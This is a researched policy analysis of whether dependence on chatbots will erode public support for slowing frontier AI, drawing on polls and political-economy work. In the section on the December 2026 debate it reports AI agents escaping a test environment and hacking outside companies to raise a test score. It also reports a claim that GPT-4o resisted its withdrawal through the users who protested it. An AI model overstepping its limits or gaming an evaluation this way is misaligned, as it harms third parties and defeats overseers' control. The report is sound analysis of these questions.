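# Whether chatbot dependence will erode public support for slowing frontier AI

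## Chatbot use and the proposals to slow frontier AI

In *Americans and AI 2026*, a report for the Pew Research Center, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found that 49% of American adults used AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in February 2026, up from a third in 2024. In the same survey, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow (2026) reported a similar share, 64%, from a late September poll by the AP-NORC Center.

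These two groups have to overlap. Even if every non-user in the Pew survey had said that AI was advancing too quickly, 12 of the 63 points would still have come from users, or about one user in four. The real overlap is probably larger. Many people therefore use chatbots while worrying about the pace of AI, and observers disagree about whether that can last. Some people argue that those who come to depend on chatbots will oppose any measure that slows AI, much as they would oppose a threat to another service they rely on. Others usually reply that most proposals would leave existing chatbots running, and that people can support safety rules for things they use every day. Both sides make assumptions about what a chatbot is and what a slowdown would stop.

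### From a training run to a chatbot

Every chatbot runs on a model, a very large set of numbers (its parameters) used to predict what comes next in a text. The developer sets these parameters through training. In the first stage, pre-training, the model processes trillions of words, and a program adjusts the parameters after each batch to improve the predictions. This can occupy thousands of chips for months. In post-training, the developer then refines the model on conversations, coding problems and other tasks, rewarding the kinds of answer it wants. Developers increasingly look to post-training for improvements, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an account of an international scientific review.

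Training produces a file of parameters, and inference means running that file to answer users. Chips process each message using the parameters, which do not change, and produce the answer one word or piece of a word at a time. A chatbot product is an app built around this process, with standing instructions, safety filters and often a web search tool. The company can change any of these without changing the model, and it can also replace the model without renaming the app.

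Today's chatbots would keep answering questions even if a law halted all training tomorrow. A trained model doesn't wear out, so a company can serve the same one for years as long as it pays for chips and electricity. The model's own knowledge would stop at the date of its training data, though web search fills part of that gap.

Companies nonetheless replace their models every few months. Customers can easily switch to a rival, so a developer with a better model wants to put it in the product quickly. A newer model may also cost less to run for the same quality of answer. Old models take up chips that the company could use for new ones, which is a reason to retire them even when some users still like them. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 when OpenAI launched it in November 2022. By July 2026 the company was releasing GPT-5.6 (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI,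 and Meta*), though most people would say they had used the same chatbot throughout.

A halt to training would eventually interrupt the release of new models, but users would keep the current one. People who depend on a chatbot might miss it if it were taken away, yet not feel a missing upgrade as a loss.

### What a restraint is

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given time and the work of training stronger ones. A restraint is any binding measure that slows, stops or sets conditions on the development of stronger models. A pause is a restraint that halts the training of models beyond some level, for a fixed time or until developers meet certain conditions.

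"Beyond some level" is commonly defined by a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. Training computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A standard approximation is six times the number of parameters times the number of words or word pieces in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion word pieces would therefore need about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above one of the thresholds in the European Union's AI Act, 10²⁵ FLOP.

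Answering a question takes far less computation than training. Inference needs roughly two operations per parameter for each word piece, so a 500-piece answer from the same model takes about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. The developer could serve about 90 billion such answers before inference used as much computation as the training run. None of those answers count toward a threshold on training computation, however many people ask for them.

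Training computation is an imperfect measure of a model's abilities, because developers can improve a model through post-training, or by letting it spend more computation on each answer, without adding much to the training total. Regulators use computation thresholds because they can estimate a model's training computation before it exists, but not its abilities.

### Four things that polls run together

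A person who tells a pollster that AI needs to be reined in could have any of four things in mind.

Regulating AI is the broadest of these proposals. It includes requirements to publish safety plans, rules on personal data and labels on AI-generated images, most of which would not delay a stronger model. Regulation counts as a restraint here only when it slows further development or makes it conditional, for example by requiring a developer to pass an outside safety test before it trains or releases a stronger model.

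Slowing AI means continuing development at a lower speed. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, has put forward the most prominent plan of this kind. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that pacing "does not mean halting model training". Companies would instead take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. A later step would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop its successor. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, loosely call this wait a "pause", but under the definition above it is a form of slowing.

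In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. In October 2025 the institute issued a second statement, which the AI Safety Newsletter reprinted. Its more than 50,000 signatories want a prohibition on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely and strong public support for it. Superintelligence does not yet exist, so no current chatbot depends on it.

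Banning a product takes away something people already use, and it can happen without any limit on training. Customers lost access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks in mid-2026 when the company suspended them to comply with US export controls, as Nolan reported. Nearly the reverse happened a few weeks later at OpenAI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said a security breach had forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI also shut off one of the models involved, but it was a research prototype the company had never meant to release, so no customer lost access to it.

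The argument from dependence applies most directly to the Anthropic case and least directly to the OpenAI one. Few poll questions let respondents distinguish between the two. The AP-NORC question that produced the 64% figure concerned only the speed of development and mentioned no specific policy. A respondent could answer "too quickly" and want a six-month pause, better privacy rules, or no action at all because they think no government could act well.

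### The slowdown debate in December 2026

The breach that alarmed Altman set off the current round of the debate. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. One of the companies was Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

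A week later, employees of the leading laboratories published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatories in early August. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many of the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause. They turned to the government because, according to the text reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, competition presses every company and country not to slow down alone. In early September, the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI safety urged the laboratories to coordinate on pace until safety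 work had caught up (New York State Assembly, 2026).

The heads of the laboratories then backed a slowdown. On September 12 Amodei called for a slower pace of improvement, chiefly because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and because the July breach could have been catastrophic with more capable agents. Altman agreed within hours, and Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction. Most of them made further statements on November 30. Amodei (2026) set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including outside audits and a speed limit on AI that improves itself, but rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* for continuing to build smarter AI but limiting how capable superintelligence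 becomes relative to people. Anthropic has also delayed pre-training its next model by six weeks on its own initiative.

The Trump administration has opposed binding limits. MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) quotes the president as saying "whoever wins AI, wins" and reports that he called the warnings exaggerated. The next day, according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, Trump said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT". House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium, arguing that China would overtake the United States. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told the laboratories to slow down if their models frightened them and to stop pretending that they needed permission. He later called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies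 can afford but start-ups can't.

Washington's main response so far is a one-page accord that six companies signed at the White House on September 29. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as self-regulation in which the signatories accept outside evaluators and board oversight, and reports that Trump called it "morally binding". No law enforces the accord, so it is not a restraint. VandeHei and Allen report that the September calls had led to no new laws by early December. The politics may shift in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress (Parekh, 2026).

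In the remarks above, Trump and Johnson worried about China, and Sacks worried about start-ups and the laboratories' motives. None of them objected that a slowdown would take chatbots away from people. If the argument from dependence is right, the public will eventually raise that objection.

### The question

Dependence here means relying on a chatbot so much that a person would feel a real loss without it, whether practical, habitual or emotional. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe once a month uses it but probably isn't dependent on it. Someone who drafts every work document with it, or talks to it each night about a divorce, probably is.

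The question is whether and by how much growing dependence on chatbots will reduce public support for slowing frontier AI, and whether that drop would determine what governments do.

People who took up chatbots may have liked AI better to begin with, so comparing users with non-users cannot show even whether chatbot use raises or lowers support for slowing AI. The question is whether a given person becomes less willing to support a restraint after coming to depend on a chatbot, and for which kind of restraint.

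The change in national support for a given restraint equals the share of adults who become dependent on chatbots multiplied by the average change in support among them. Suppose daily use stands in for dependence. Now, 24% of adults use chatbots daily. If that share doubled, and dependence lowered support by 20 percentage points among the new daily users, national support would fall by 0.24 × 20, or just under 5 points. For the doubling alone to bring a 64% majority below half, support among the new daily users would have to fall by almost 60 points.

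That sum is only a guide to scale. It leaves out existing daily users, whose dependence could deepen. The 64% comes from a question about pace, and a specific measure such as a pause may start with much less support. A proposal with 52% support could lose its majority after a shift that would barely change the 64% figure.

It is harder to say whether such a loss would decide policy. A clear majority already thought AI was developing too fast in September, and no law followed. Lawmakers respond to opinions that affect votes, and what people tell a pollster may have little effect on how they vote. A small group of people who would be angry to lose a chatbot could therefore influence lawmakers more than a large majority with a mild preference for caution. The majority could instead have more influence if another incident like the one in July makes more voters care about the pace of AI than about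 their next chatbot upgrade.

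## The argument that dependent users will oppose restraint

In online debates about pausing AI, some people have come close to objecting on behalf of chatbot users. One participant in a mid-2026 debate doubted that the public dislikes AI as much as supporters of a pause believe. People don't want the world to end, the participant wrote, but they welcome easier access to knowledge, and AI apps have topped the app-store charts for years. Another said a pause would be politically toxic no matter when it came, and compared it to pausing electricity until it could no longer electrocute anyone. This objection was more about regulators than users. The participant cited nuclear power to argue that an agency that exists to keep a technology paused would never have a reason to let it resume.

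Some AI safety researchers point to GPT-4o, a model known for its warmth and flattery, which OpenAI withdrew in 2025 and brought back after users protested. One researcher described this as a real case of a model resisting shutdown, with the help of people whose priorities it had rewritten. Critics replied that GPT-4o had shown no sign of a plan. They said upset users had asked the chatbot how to save it, and it had suggested things to say. Some added that many of these users had lost something of real value and had good reason to complain. Even if no model plans for this, companies may keep the models that inspire the most attachment, because people protest when those are withdrawn.

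Both examples stop well short of a blocked slowdown. App-store rankings measure how many people want an app, and the GPT-4o protests changed a company's decision, not a government's. Anyone who expects dependence to stop a slowdown of frontier AI has to accept five premises:

1. Many people come to depend on chatbots.
2. They see restraint as a threat to the chatbot they have, or to the better one they expect.
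3. For them the loss is immediate and personal, while the benefit of restraint is diffuse and uncertain.
4. They turn this into political pressure, on their own or because companies organise them.
5. Politicians give way, or never propose the restraint at all.

### Why users might feel threatened

The fullest account of how this could work predates chatbots. In *Are We All Amazon Primed?*, Culpepper and Thelen (2019) asked why politicians defer to companies such as Amazon, Google and Uber. They doubted that lobbying and the threat to move jobs were enough to explain it, and proposed another source of influence, "platform power", which a company gains when many people get goods, services or information through it and make it part of their daily lives.

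Users of a company with platform power both depend on it and love it, so they take its side against regulators. Dependence alone does not have this effect. People depend on their electricity company but do not love it, and they want the state to keep it in check. They may love Lego, but they can do without it. So it matters how users feel about OpenAI or Google as well as how much they rely on a chatbot. Someone who needs ChatGPT for work but distrusts OpenAI might want more regulation. Surveys can measure both reliance and trust.

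Users also have to connect restraint with their own chatbot. Tristan Harris, who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology and wants stronger limits on AI, told the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) that for most people AI feels beneficial "99% of the time". He said they picture a blinking cursor in a chatbot that has just explained why the washing machine is broken, and they cannot see how it could go rogue. Someone who pictures AI this way could easily understand "slow down AI" as a plan to take away their chatbot.

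Culpepper and Thelen accept that users have no reason, in theory, to oppose a rule that doesn't inconvenience them, but expect some wariness in practice, partly because many people trust technology companies more than the government. In an American survey from early 2018, 56% wanted technology companies to restrict false information online even at some cost to freedom of information, and only 39% wanted the government to do so. To test whether this wariness extends to frontier AI, researchers could describe the same restraint to two groups, tell only one group that existing chatbots would keep running, and compare how much each group supports the restraint.

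A loss also tends to hurt more than an equal gain pleases. Psychologists call this loss aversion, and a well-known estimate by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gives losses a little over twice the weight of gains. Take a user who thinks only of their own interests. They would back a restraint if

*p × B > λ × L*

where *L* is the value of what the restraint costs them, *λ* is the extra weight they give to a loss (about 2.25), *B* is what avoiding a disaster is worth to them, and *p* is how much they think the restraint lowers the chance of that disaster.

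Suppose a user values a chatbot at $20 a month and a restraint would remove it for a year. The loss is $240, which feels like $540 if losses weigh 2.25 times as much as gains. If the user thinks the restraint lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, avoiding the disaster must be worth more than $54,000 to them for them to support it. Now suppose the restraint only delays an upgrade worth an extra $5 a month. If the user doesn't yet think of the upgrade as theirs, the delay is a missed gain of $60, and the threshold falls to $6,000. If they had come to expect the upgrade, the delay feels like a loss, and the threshold is $13,500. The threshold therefore depends on what users expect as well as what they have.

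Even $54,000 is a small sum compared with one's own life. A user who believed that a restraint would cut their chance of dying by a percentage point would probably give up a chatbot for it. People who expect users to resist must therefore assume that most users see the danger as remote, doubt that the restraint would help, or never make the comparison. Researchers can survey users about all three, though users may react to a real loss differently from how they say they would. Culpepper and Thelen point to a similar gap over privacy, which people say they value in surveys but give up for small discounts or a little convenience.

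### From annoyed users to worried politicians

Most people who dislike a policy do nothing about it, because writing to a lawmaker takes time and one letter rarely changes the result. People would also benefit from a safer world or a freely available chatbot without working for either. Both sides of a dispute over AI therefore struggle to get supporters to act, though a company can solve this problem for its own side.

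When a city threatened to regulate Uber, the company often added a tab to its app that let riders send the city government their disapproval at the push of a button, Culpepper and Thelen write. Uber chose the wording of these messages, so it controlled what politicians heard from "the public". Its terms of service in 2017 also let it use the information it collected to tell riders about elections and referendums that affected its services. An information service can do much the same. Google used its own services to lobby Australians against a law that would make it pay for news, according to Good Authority's *Uber wants to limit its drivers’ rights in California*, an interview with Thelen.

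A chatbot company could put a similar button above the box where people type. Its chatbot could also draft a letter in each user's own words, based on what that person used it for, which Uber's app could not do. Lawmakers usually discount identical form letters, but they would find it harder to recognize these as form letters.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, who previously worked for Airbnb, has thought about users as a political force. In remarks to The New Yorker, reprinted in Chief Organizer's *Tech as a Scary and Bully Political Force* (2024), he said that labour unions and political parties could once turn out large numbers of voters, but that now "the platforms are really the only ones who can speak to everyone". He said that 15,000 Airbnb hosts could affect a mayoral race and that 50,000 votes could matter in a race for Congress. Charles Duhigg, who wrote the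 article, added that a huge user base guarantees nothing, since voters respond only to appeals they find persuasive.

Lapowsky reports in *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight* that Lehane now describes AI as "a basic right". If voters came to agree, restraint would look to them like taking away something that belonged to them. The political methods in Lapowsky's profile are more conventional, though, and include a well-funded political action committee that runs advertisements against a supporter of AI regulation. Lapowsky does not report any attempt to mobilise ChatGPT users. Researchers could observe whether companies try this and how many users respond.

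It is harder to observe politicians giving way. Culpepper and Thelen argue that platform power mostly works in advance, because lawmakers avoid proposals they expect to anger users. A bill that nobody introduces leaves no vote to study. Researchers could instead interview lawmakers and their staff about what they decided not to propose. They could also compare the fate of bills that would interrupt a popular product with that of other bills.

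Politicians may listen even to a minority if its votes depend on the issue. In *Regulating AI*, the political economist Callander (2025) attributes an interest group's strength to the number of votes it can deliver, public sympathy, money, and having its voters in the right places. Chatbot users are well placed because they live in every district. Most Airbnb guests, by contrast, could not vote in the cities they stayed in, and Culpepper and Thelen think this helps explain why mayors restricted Airbnb more than Uber.

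Yet the number of votes at stake could be small. Suppose that half of the 24% of adults who use chatbots daily felt threatened by a restraint, and that one in ten of those changed their vote because of it. The people who changed their vote would make up 1.2% of adults, or about 7,000 people in an average House district. That is far below Lehane's 50,000, though enough to decide a close race. An equal number of voters who felt as strongly in favour of the restraint would cancel them out.

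Culpepper and Thelen also describe how companies lose this protection. Users may discover that a company's interests conflict with their own, as many Europeans did in 2013 when Edward Snowden revealed that American intelligence agencies were collecting data through the big platforms. The privacy law that the European Parliament was working on at the time came out considerably stronger. An issue may also lead people to think as citizens instead of customers, as happened when Danish unions made the dispute over Uber about unpaid taxes and the welfare state. A strong version of the argument from dependence therefore has to include the claim that people will think about frontier AI mainly as customers.

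### What happens if governments wait

Dependence may also grow as chatbot use spreads, and people who arrange their work around a tool have more to lose each year. On this view, restraint that is difficult today could be impossible in five years.

Callander analyzes a similar problem in regulating the AI industry. At first a policymaker doesn't know which rules AI needs, and she can learn much of what she needs to know only by seeing the technology in use. But wider use makes the industry richer and politically stronger. By the time she knows what to do, she may have lost the power to do it. Callander gives the example of cryptocurrency companies, whose enormous market valuations helped them become the largest political contributors in the 2024 US elections.

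In Callander's account, the main force is the industry's power, and users matter only as one source of it. The logic is much the same if dependence takes that role. Evidence of danger raises support for a restraint over time and dependence lowers it, so waiting helps only in years when the evidence adds more support than dependence removes. If dependence lowers support by two points a year and a serious incident raises it by ten, support would be four points higher after a three-year wait that ended with an incident, but six points lower after the same wait without one. Pollsters could estimate the effect of dependence by putting the same question every year to the same people, including some who begin to rely on chatbots between polls.

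People draw opposite lessons from this, and one is to give up on a pause. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, took a view close to this well before the current debate. In The New Yorker's podcast episode *Geoffrey Hinton*, he said it was "not unreasonable" to wish that AI would go away, but that this would not happen because it was "just so useful". IT World Canada's *The world according to Hinton* quotes him giving a different reason, that there was "too much economic gain from going fast". That reason would hold even if no user felt attached to a chatbot. Someone who accepts either reason would sensibly work on making AI safe at whatever speed it arrives.

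The other lesson is to act sooner. In an April 2026 interview summarised in Shortform's *AI Expert Warns* (2026), Harris called for regulation before society becomes irreversibly dependent on AI systems that lack adequate safeguards. Callander also favours acting early. While they still have the power, legislators could give an independent agency authority over AI, even before anyone knows exactly which rules it should make. Culpepper and Thelen likewise expected courts and competition authorities to be the most durable check on platforms, because those bodies don't answer directly to consumers.

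Dependence could lead supporters of a pause either to give up or to hurry, according to whether they think it is already too strong to overcome. Some would still rather wait, because they fear that stopping before the danger is obvious would cause a backlash and make a later pause harder. One participant in the 2026 debate compared this with the opposition that built up to Covid restrictions. Another replied that lockdowns disrupted everyone's life, whereas a pause in AI research would barely affect most people.

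### Who defends the argument

People seem more often to assume than to argue that dependent users will oppose restraint. Culpepper and Thelen explain the politics of dependence, but they write about shopping, transport and search. Callander writes about AI but focuses on the industry. Hinton gave usefulness as a reason only in passing.

Opponents of a pause can also make a long political case against it without appealing to users' dependence on chatbots. Leicht does so in *Press Play To Continue*, which attacks a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would halt the construction of data centres. Leicht expects the bill to fail because its support comes from the outer wings of both parties, and passing the Senate requires votes from the middle. If a pause did pass, Leicht argues, it would probably be a hurried national one, since an international treaty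 would take much longer than an election campaign allows. Chips, money and researchers would then move to countries with no pause. Leicht addresses these objections to people who already fear a catastrophe from AI.

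## The argument that users can support restraint

People who doubt that dependence will turn users against restraint give three main reasons. Most proposals would leave today's chatbots running. People often accept rules on products they like when the rules make those products safer. And many people who use AI neither like where it is heading nor trust the companies that make it.

Each reason can hold even if the others fail. If a law did shut down existing chatbots, users might still accept it as a safety measure, as they accept the recall of a faulty car. Users who didn't believe the safety case might still support the law because they distrust OpenAI or fear for their jobs.

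### Keeping the chatbots people already have

Campaigners for a pause have long tried to reassure users that they could keep the AI they already have. In answers to questions about its 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute explained that the pause would not cover systems already on the market (FLI, 2023). The *FAQ* of PauseAI, a volunteer campaign for an international pause, says that almost all existing AI and most future models would stay legal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), goes much further and would halt all frontier development. Even so, it promises to do this "while preserving access to current, beneficial AI applications".

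Under proposals like these, users would give up only a better chatbot they have never tried. The participant in the mid-2026 debate who contrasted a pause with Covid lockdowns thought people would argue about a pause as an abstract political question and exaggerate its benefits and harms. If that is right, people's dependence on chatbots hardly matters, because someone who talks to one every night could keep doing so.

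Some dependent users might even benefit from a slowdown. The people who protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o wanted to keep an old model, and companies that released fewer new models would have less reason to retire old ones.

This reasoning works best for a short pause. MIRI expects its halt could last decades, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives a training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4. Companies could keep running their present models but could not train equally capable replacements. A pause could also affect people's jobs or savings if investors had counted on stronger models. And users have to believe the reassurance, which may be difficult if the company that runs their chatbot contradicts it.

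### Safety rules on products people like

Dependence on chatbots could increase support for safety rules. Drivers like their cars and also want them to protect people in a crash, and few see crash standards as an attack on driving. A frequent driver gains more from good brakes than someone who drives once a month. Similarly, a person who confides in a chatbot every night has more reason than an occasional user to care whether anyone has tested it.

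Medicines are a closer parallel to frontier AI, because regulators delay new drugs while older ones stay on sale. *Pause For Thought*, an account of a 2023 debate among people worried about AI, describes some agreement on a similar arrangement. Governments would ban frontier models above some level of training computation, and either leave smaller models alone or put them under an agency like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States.

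In both parallels, people have sometimes resisted safety rules. Nearly every 1974 car sold in the United States had a device that kept it from starting until the people in front fastened their seat belts. Drivers hated it, and in October 1974 Congress barred regulators from requiring it. In 1988, AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs, because the approved ones could not save them. People may accept a safety rule until it gets in their way every day, or until they badly need the product it delays. A pause on training would avoid the first problem, but it could still run into the second if patients came to believe that a stronger model would cure them.

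Crash standards also protect buyers from a danger everyone has seen. Limits on frontier AI are meant to prevent a disaster that has not happened, and users may not feel safer with them. Child-safety rules for chatbots are more like crash standards, so support for those rules may not carry over to a pause.

Some people who are enthusiastic about technology support a pause. PauseAI describes most of its members as techno-optimists and many as gadget lovers. The novelist Robin Sloan, who has been "grappling" with this technology for ten years, also thinks the world would benefit from a pause in frontier development. However, people who join a campaign tell us little about how often the two attitudes go together.

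### Using AI without approving of it

App-store rankings and user numbers show that people want chatbots only if people approve of what they use, and economists have found that this assumption can be badly wrong. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with real payments to measure what TikTok and Instagram were worth to college students. The standard measure is how much a student would need to be paid to give up an app while everyone else kept it. By that measure, the apps made students better off. But part of that payment only compensates students for missing what everyone else is doing on the app. Once the researchers took this into account, they found that the apps made students worse off on the whole.

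*Product market traps in social media* (2026) defines a product market trap as a situation in which many people feel pressure to use a product because others do, even though they would prefer that it did not exist.

Competition can create similar pressure to use ChatGPT, even though people don't need friends on it for it to be useful. A student whose classmates write essays with AI may fall behind without it, as may an employee whose colleagues finish reports in half the time. Take the user in the earlier example who valued a chatbot at $20 a month, and suppose half of that value came from keeping up with other people. If a rule took chatbots away from everyone, this user would lose only the other half, or $10 a month. The rule would then be worthwhile to them if they valued avoiding a disaster at $27,000, instead of $54,000. Researchers could test this by asking students how much money they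 would want to give up chatbots if nobody else did, and then how much they would want if the whole class gave them up too.

Nilay Patel, who edits the technology site The Verge, argued in an April 2026 essay, *THE PEOPLE DO NOT YEARN FOR AUTOMATION*, that advertising can't fix AI's unpopularity, which many technology executives see as a marketing problem. "You can't advertise people out of reacting to their own experiences," he wrote. He noted that ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users at the time and that nearly everyone had met AI in Google searches or seen AI "slop" in their feeds. Patel blames "software brain", his term for the habit of seeing the world as a set of databases that code can control. In his view, people who think this way are excited about automating their lives, but most others aren't, and they resent having to organise their lives to suit software.

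Distrust of AI can grow as people become more familiar with it. In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), a two-wave Swiss survey, the share of responses that rejected AI outright in decisions such as hiring rose from 24% to 30%. But neither that survey nor Patel's essay distinguishes the chatbots people choose to use from the AI that others impose on them. Someone who loves the first but hates the second might tell a pollster that they dislike AI and still object to losing ChatGPT.

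Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* objects that OpenAI and Anthropic never asked people whether they wanted chatbots. Even satisfied users have agreed only to use the current product, and they had no say in whether their subscriptions should help pay for a much stronger model.

### Sun's account of AI populism

The San Francisco journalist Jasmine Sun has reported on the politics that can grow out of this distrust. *my week with the AI populists* describes her trip to Washington in February 2026, where she met people who did not accept high usage as proof that ChatGPT made anyone better off. They felt social media had suckered them and were determined not to let the big technology companies win again. Sun asked how everyone could use AI daily and still tell pollsters they hated it.

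Sun offered an answer two months later in *AI populism's warning shots* (2026), which defined AI populism as a worldview that treats AI as both a normal technology and "an elite political project to be resisted." AI populists believe that out-of-touch billionaires are pushing AI onto an unwilling public in order to lay people off and watch them more closely. They don't much care whether ChatGPT is personally useful, because they object to what AI will do to society. An AI populist could use ChatGPT every day and still vote to limit AI, much as someone who drives to work can oppose a new motorway.

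Sun draws on the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey, who argues that people judge new technology by how it affects their incomes. The telescope let astronomers do something new without putting many people out of work, but the power loom replaced hand-loom weavers, who resisted it. A chatbot could help an employee with a report this year and make that employee's job unnecessary a few years later. Dependence at work might then increase opposition to AI, since employers could stop paying people for the tasks they hand to a chatbot.

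Sun's reporting draws mainly on people already involved in AI politics, so it cannot show how many ordinary users think this way. In May, Sun told the podcast Bankless that AI populism was not yet a primary force in American politics but was rising extremely quickly. It had brought together family-first conservatives, antitrust campaigners and environmentalists, who otherwise rarely cooperate.

These groups might not keep supporting a pause together. In a June interview reported by Qureshi (2026), Sun said he expects the anger to last until people feel they will share in AI's gains. Sun has also called for a "grand bargain" to redistribute those gains. Some AI populists might accept that deal and let frontier development continue, which would not address the concerns of people who fear a catastrophe.

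### How dislike of AI could have an effect

Public dislike slows AI only if it changes what someone with power does. *Public anti-AI sentiment can be useful*, a 2025 post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, sets out three ways this could happen:

- **Permission.** People with leverage find it easier to use it when the public is on their side. Journalists who attacked American monopolies in the early 1900s had readers who already resented them, and their reporting helped Theodore Roosevelt break up the trusts. A whistleblower at an AI company might likewise expect a warm reception.
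- **Promises.** Companies say what the public wants to hear. Even insincere promises give activists and investors something to hold them to.
- **Friction.** Opposition slows down politics, especially in cities and states. San Francisco and Boston restricted facial recognition, for example. Companies that fear the next such rule may spend more on safety, or at least on public relations.

The writer thinks public opinion is much better at stopping things than at starting them, and sees this as an advantage for safety. It is an advantage when residents want to stop a data centre. But a pause requires a new law, so if chatbot users object, they will have the advantage because they only have to stop the law from passing.

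The post names low salience as the main obstacle. When Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, fewer than 0.5% named anything to do with advancing technology. The writer proposed talking more about job loss and surveillance, which worry people more than extinction does, but did not know which messages would backfire. One commenter said that ill-informed attacks on AI art had already driven people to join an online community that wants faster progress. The obstacle had shrunk by April 2026, when, according to Sun, AI was gaining salience among American voters faster than any other issue.

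### Grace's case for an early pause

The mid-2026 debate began with a short argument by Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts. Many people who fear advanced AI want to pause later, partly because they expect a backlash against an early pause. They also hope more capable AI will help with safety research during the pause, and they think the public will tolerate a pause for only a few months.

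Grace doubted all of this. Stopping takes time, Grace argued, so anyone who waits for the last safe moment will probably miss it, and people cannot tell how dangerous the newest models are. A first pause would also make a second one easier, because governments would have built the systems to carry one out and the public would know that a pause was possible.

Grace thinks the public already dislikes AI intensely but feels powerless, partly because people have accepted the idea that technological progress is unstoppable. On this view, more of them would act if they saw institutions change its course. This challenges the argument from dependence, which treats inaction as a sign that people are content. A successful restriction would help test the two views, because resigned people should become more active afterward, while contented users should complain. One participant suggested that blocking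 AI releases might be one of Trump's most popular moves, but offered no polling.

The participant who brought up opposition to the Covid restrictions doubted that practice helps unless people remember the earlier measure as fair and effective. A first pause that interrupted chatbots for no visible benefit could therefore make a second one harder to win support for. Grace's argument is much less vulnerable to this objection if most people barely notice the first pause.

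In *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, Dickens (2026) made a point similar to Callander's, that waiting would give the industry more money to fight for. But Dickens also hoped that if AI takes people's jobs, their anger will outweigh the money. The spread of AI could therefore increase opposition to it as well as dependence on it.

### How a restraint is designed and described

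An intermediate view is that users have no fixed attitude to restraint and will react to what a particular measure takes away, or what they think it does. Someone who sees "Pause AI" as a threat to ChatGPT might still agree that companies should pass a safety test before training a stronger model. In the mid-2026 debate, one participant complained that "pause now" could mean many things, and another thought a pause would not succeed unless its supporters said what would end it.

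Detailed proposals can be less exciting, though. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* says protests with hedged demands, such as asking chief executives to pause if everyone else does, "can only rally so many people". Sloan went to a Stop AI march partly "in support of simplicity and clarity". A blunt slogan may attract people who already hate AI but alarm users who would have accepted the actual policy.

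### Where the two sides part

The two sides disagree about:

1. how many people depend on chatbots, and for what;
2. whether AI users are less willing than non-users to support regulation and a slower pace;
3. whether using a chatbot changes people's views on limits, or people who already like AI are more likely to use one;
4. whether support for slowing AI has fallen as use has grown;
5. whether limits on frontier AI would interrupt existing chatbots or leave them to fall behind;
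6. what people do when they lose a chatbot, and whether they blame the company or the government;
7. whether people who accept child-safety and companion-chatbot rules would also accept limits on frontier AI;
8. whether chatbot users vote, donate or lobby to protect their access, and whether they outweigh people who want restraint.

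## How many people depend on chatbots, and for what

Surveys usually measure how often people use chatbots, not how much they would mind losing them. Some people open ChatGPT every day out of curiosity and would hardly miss it, while someone with dyslexia might use it only for the occasional important letter but need it then.

Psychologists have written questionnaires that come closer to measuring dependence. One item is about feeling uneasy, anxious or upset when unable to use a chatbot. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) compared several of these questionnaires with young adults' judgements of their own dependence. The items that best matched those judgements were mostly about reliance, such as always needing a chatbot to be available. National estimates have to start from cruder questions about how often people use chatbots and what for.

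### Occasional and daily use

About half of the Americans who use chatbots use them every day. A February 2026 survey by Gottfried and colleagues found that 25% of adults used them several times a week or less, 8% about once a day, 12% several times a day and 4% almost constantly. People who use a chatbot several times a day have probably built it into their routine, though the survey doesn't measure how they would cope without it.

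The number of users may grow more slowly in future. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) reported in *Why don't people use chatbots?* that 67% of non-users thought they were unlikely to start within a year, and 60% gave lack of interest as a major reason for not using chatbots. Only 21% thought they were at least somewhat likely to start. If they all did, about 60% of adults would use chatbots. But people are often wrong about their future habits, and many who started using chatbots since 2024 may not have expected to.

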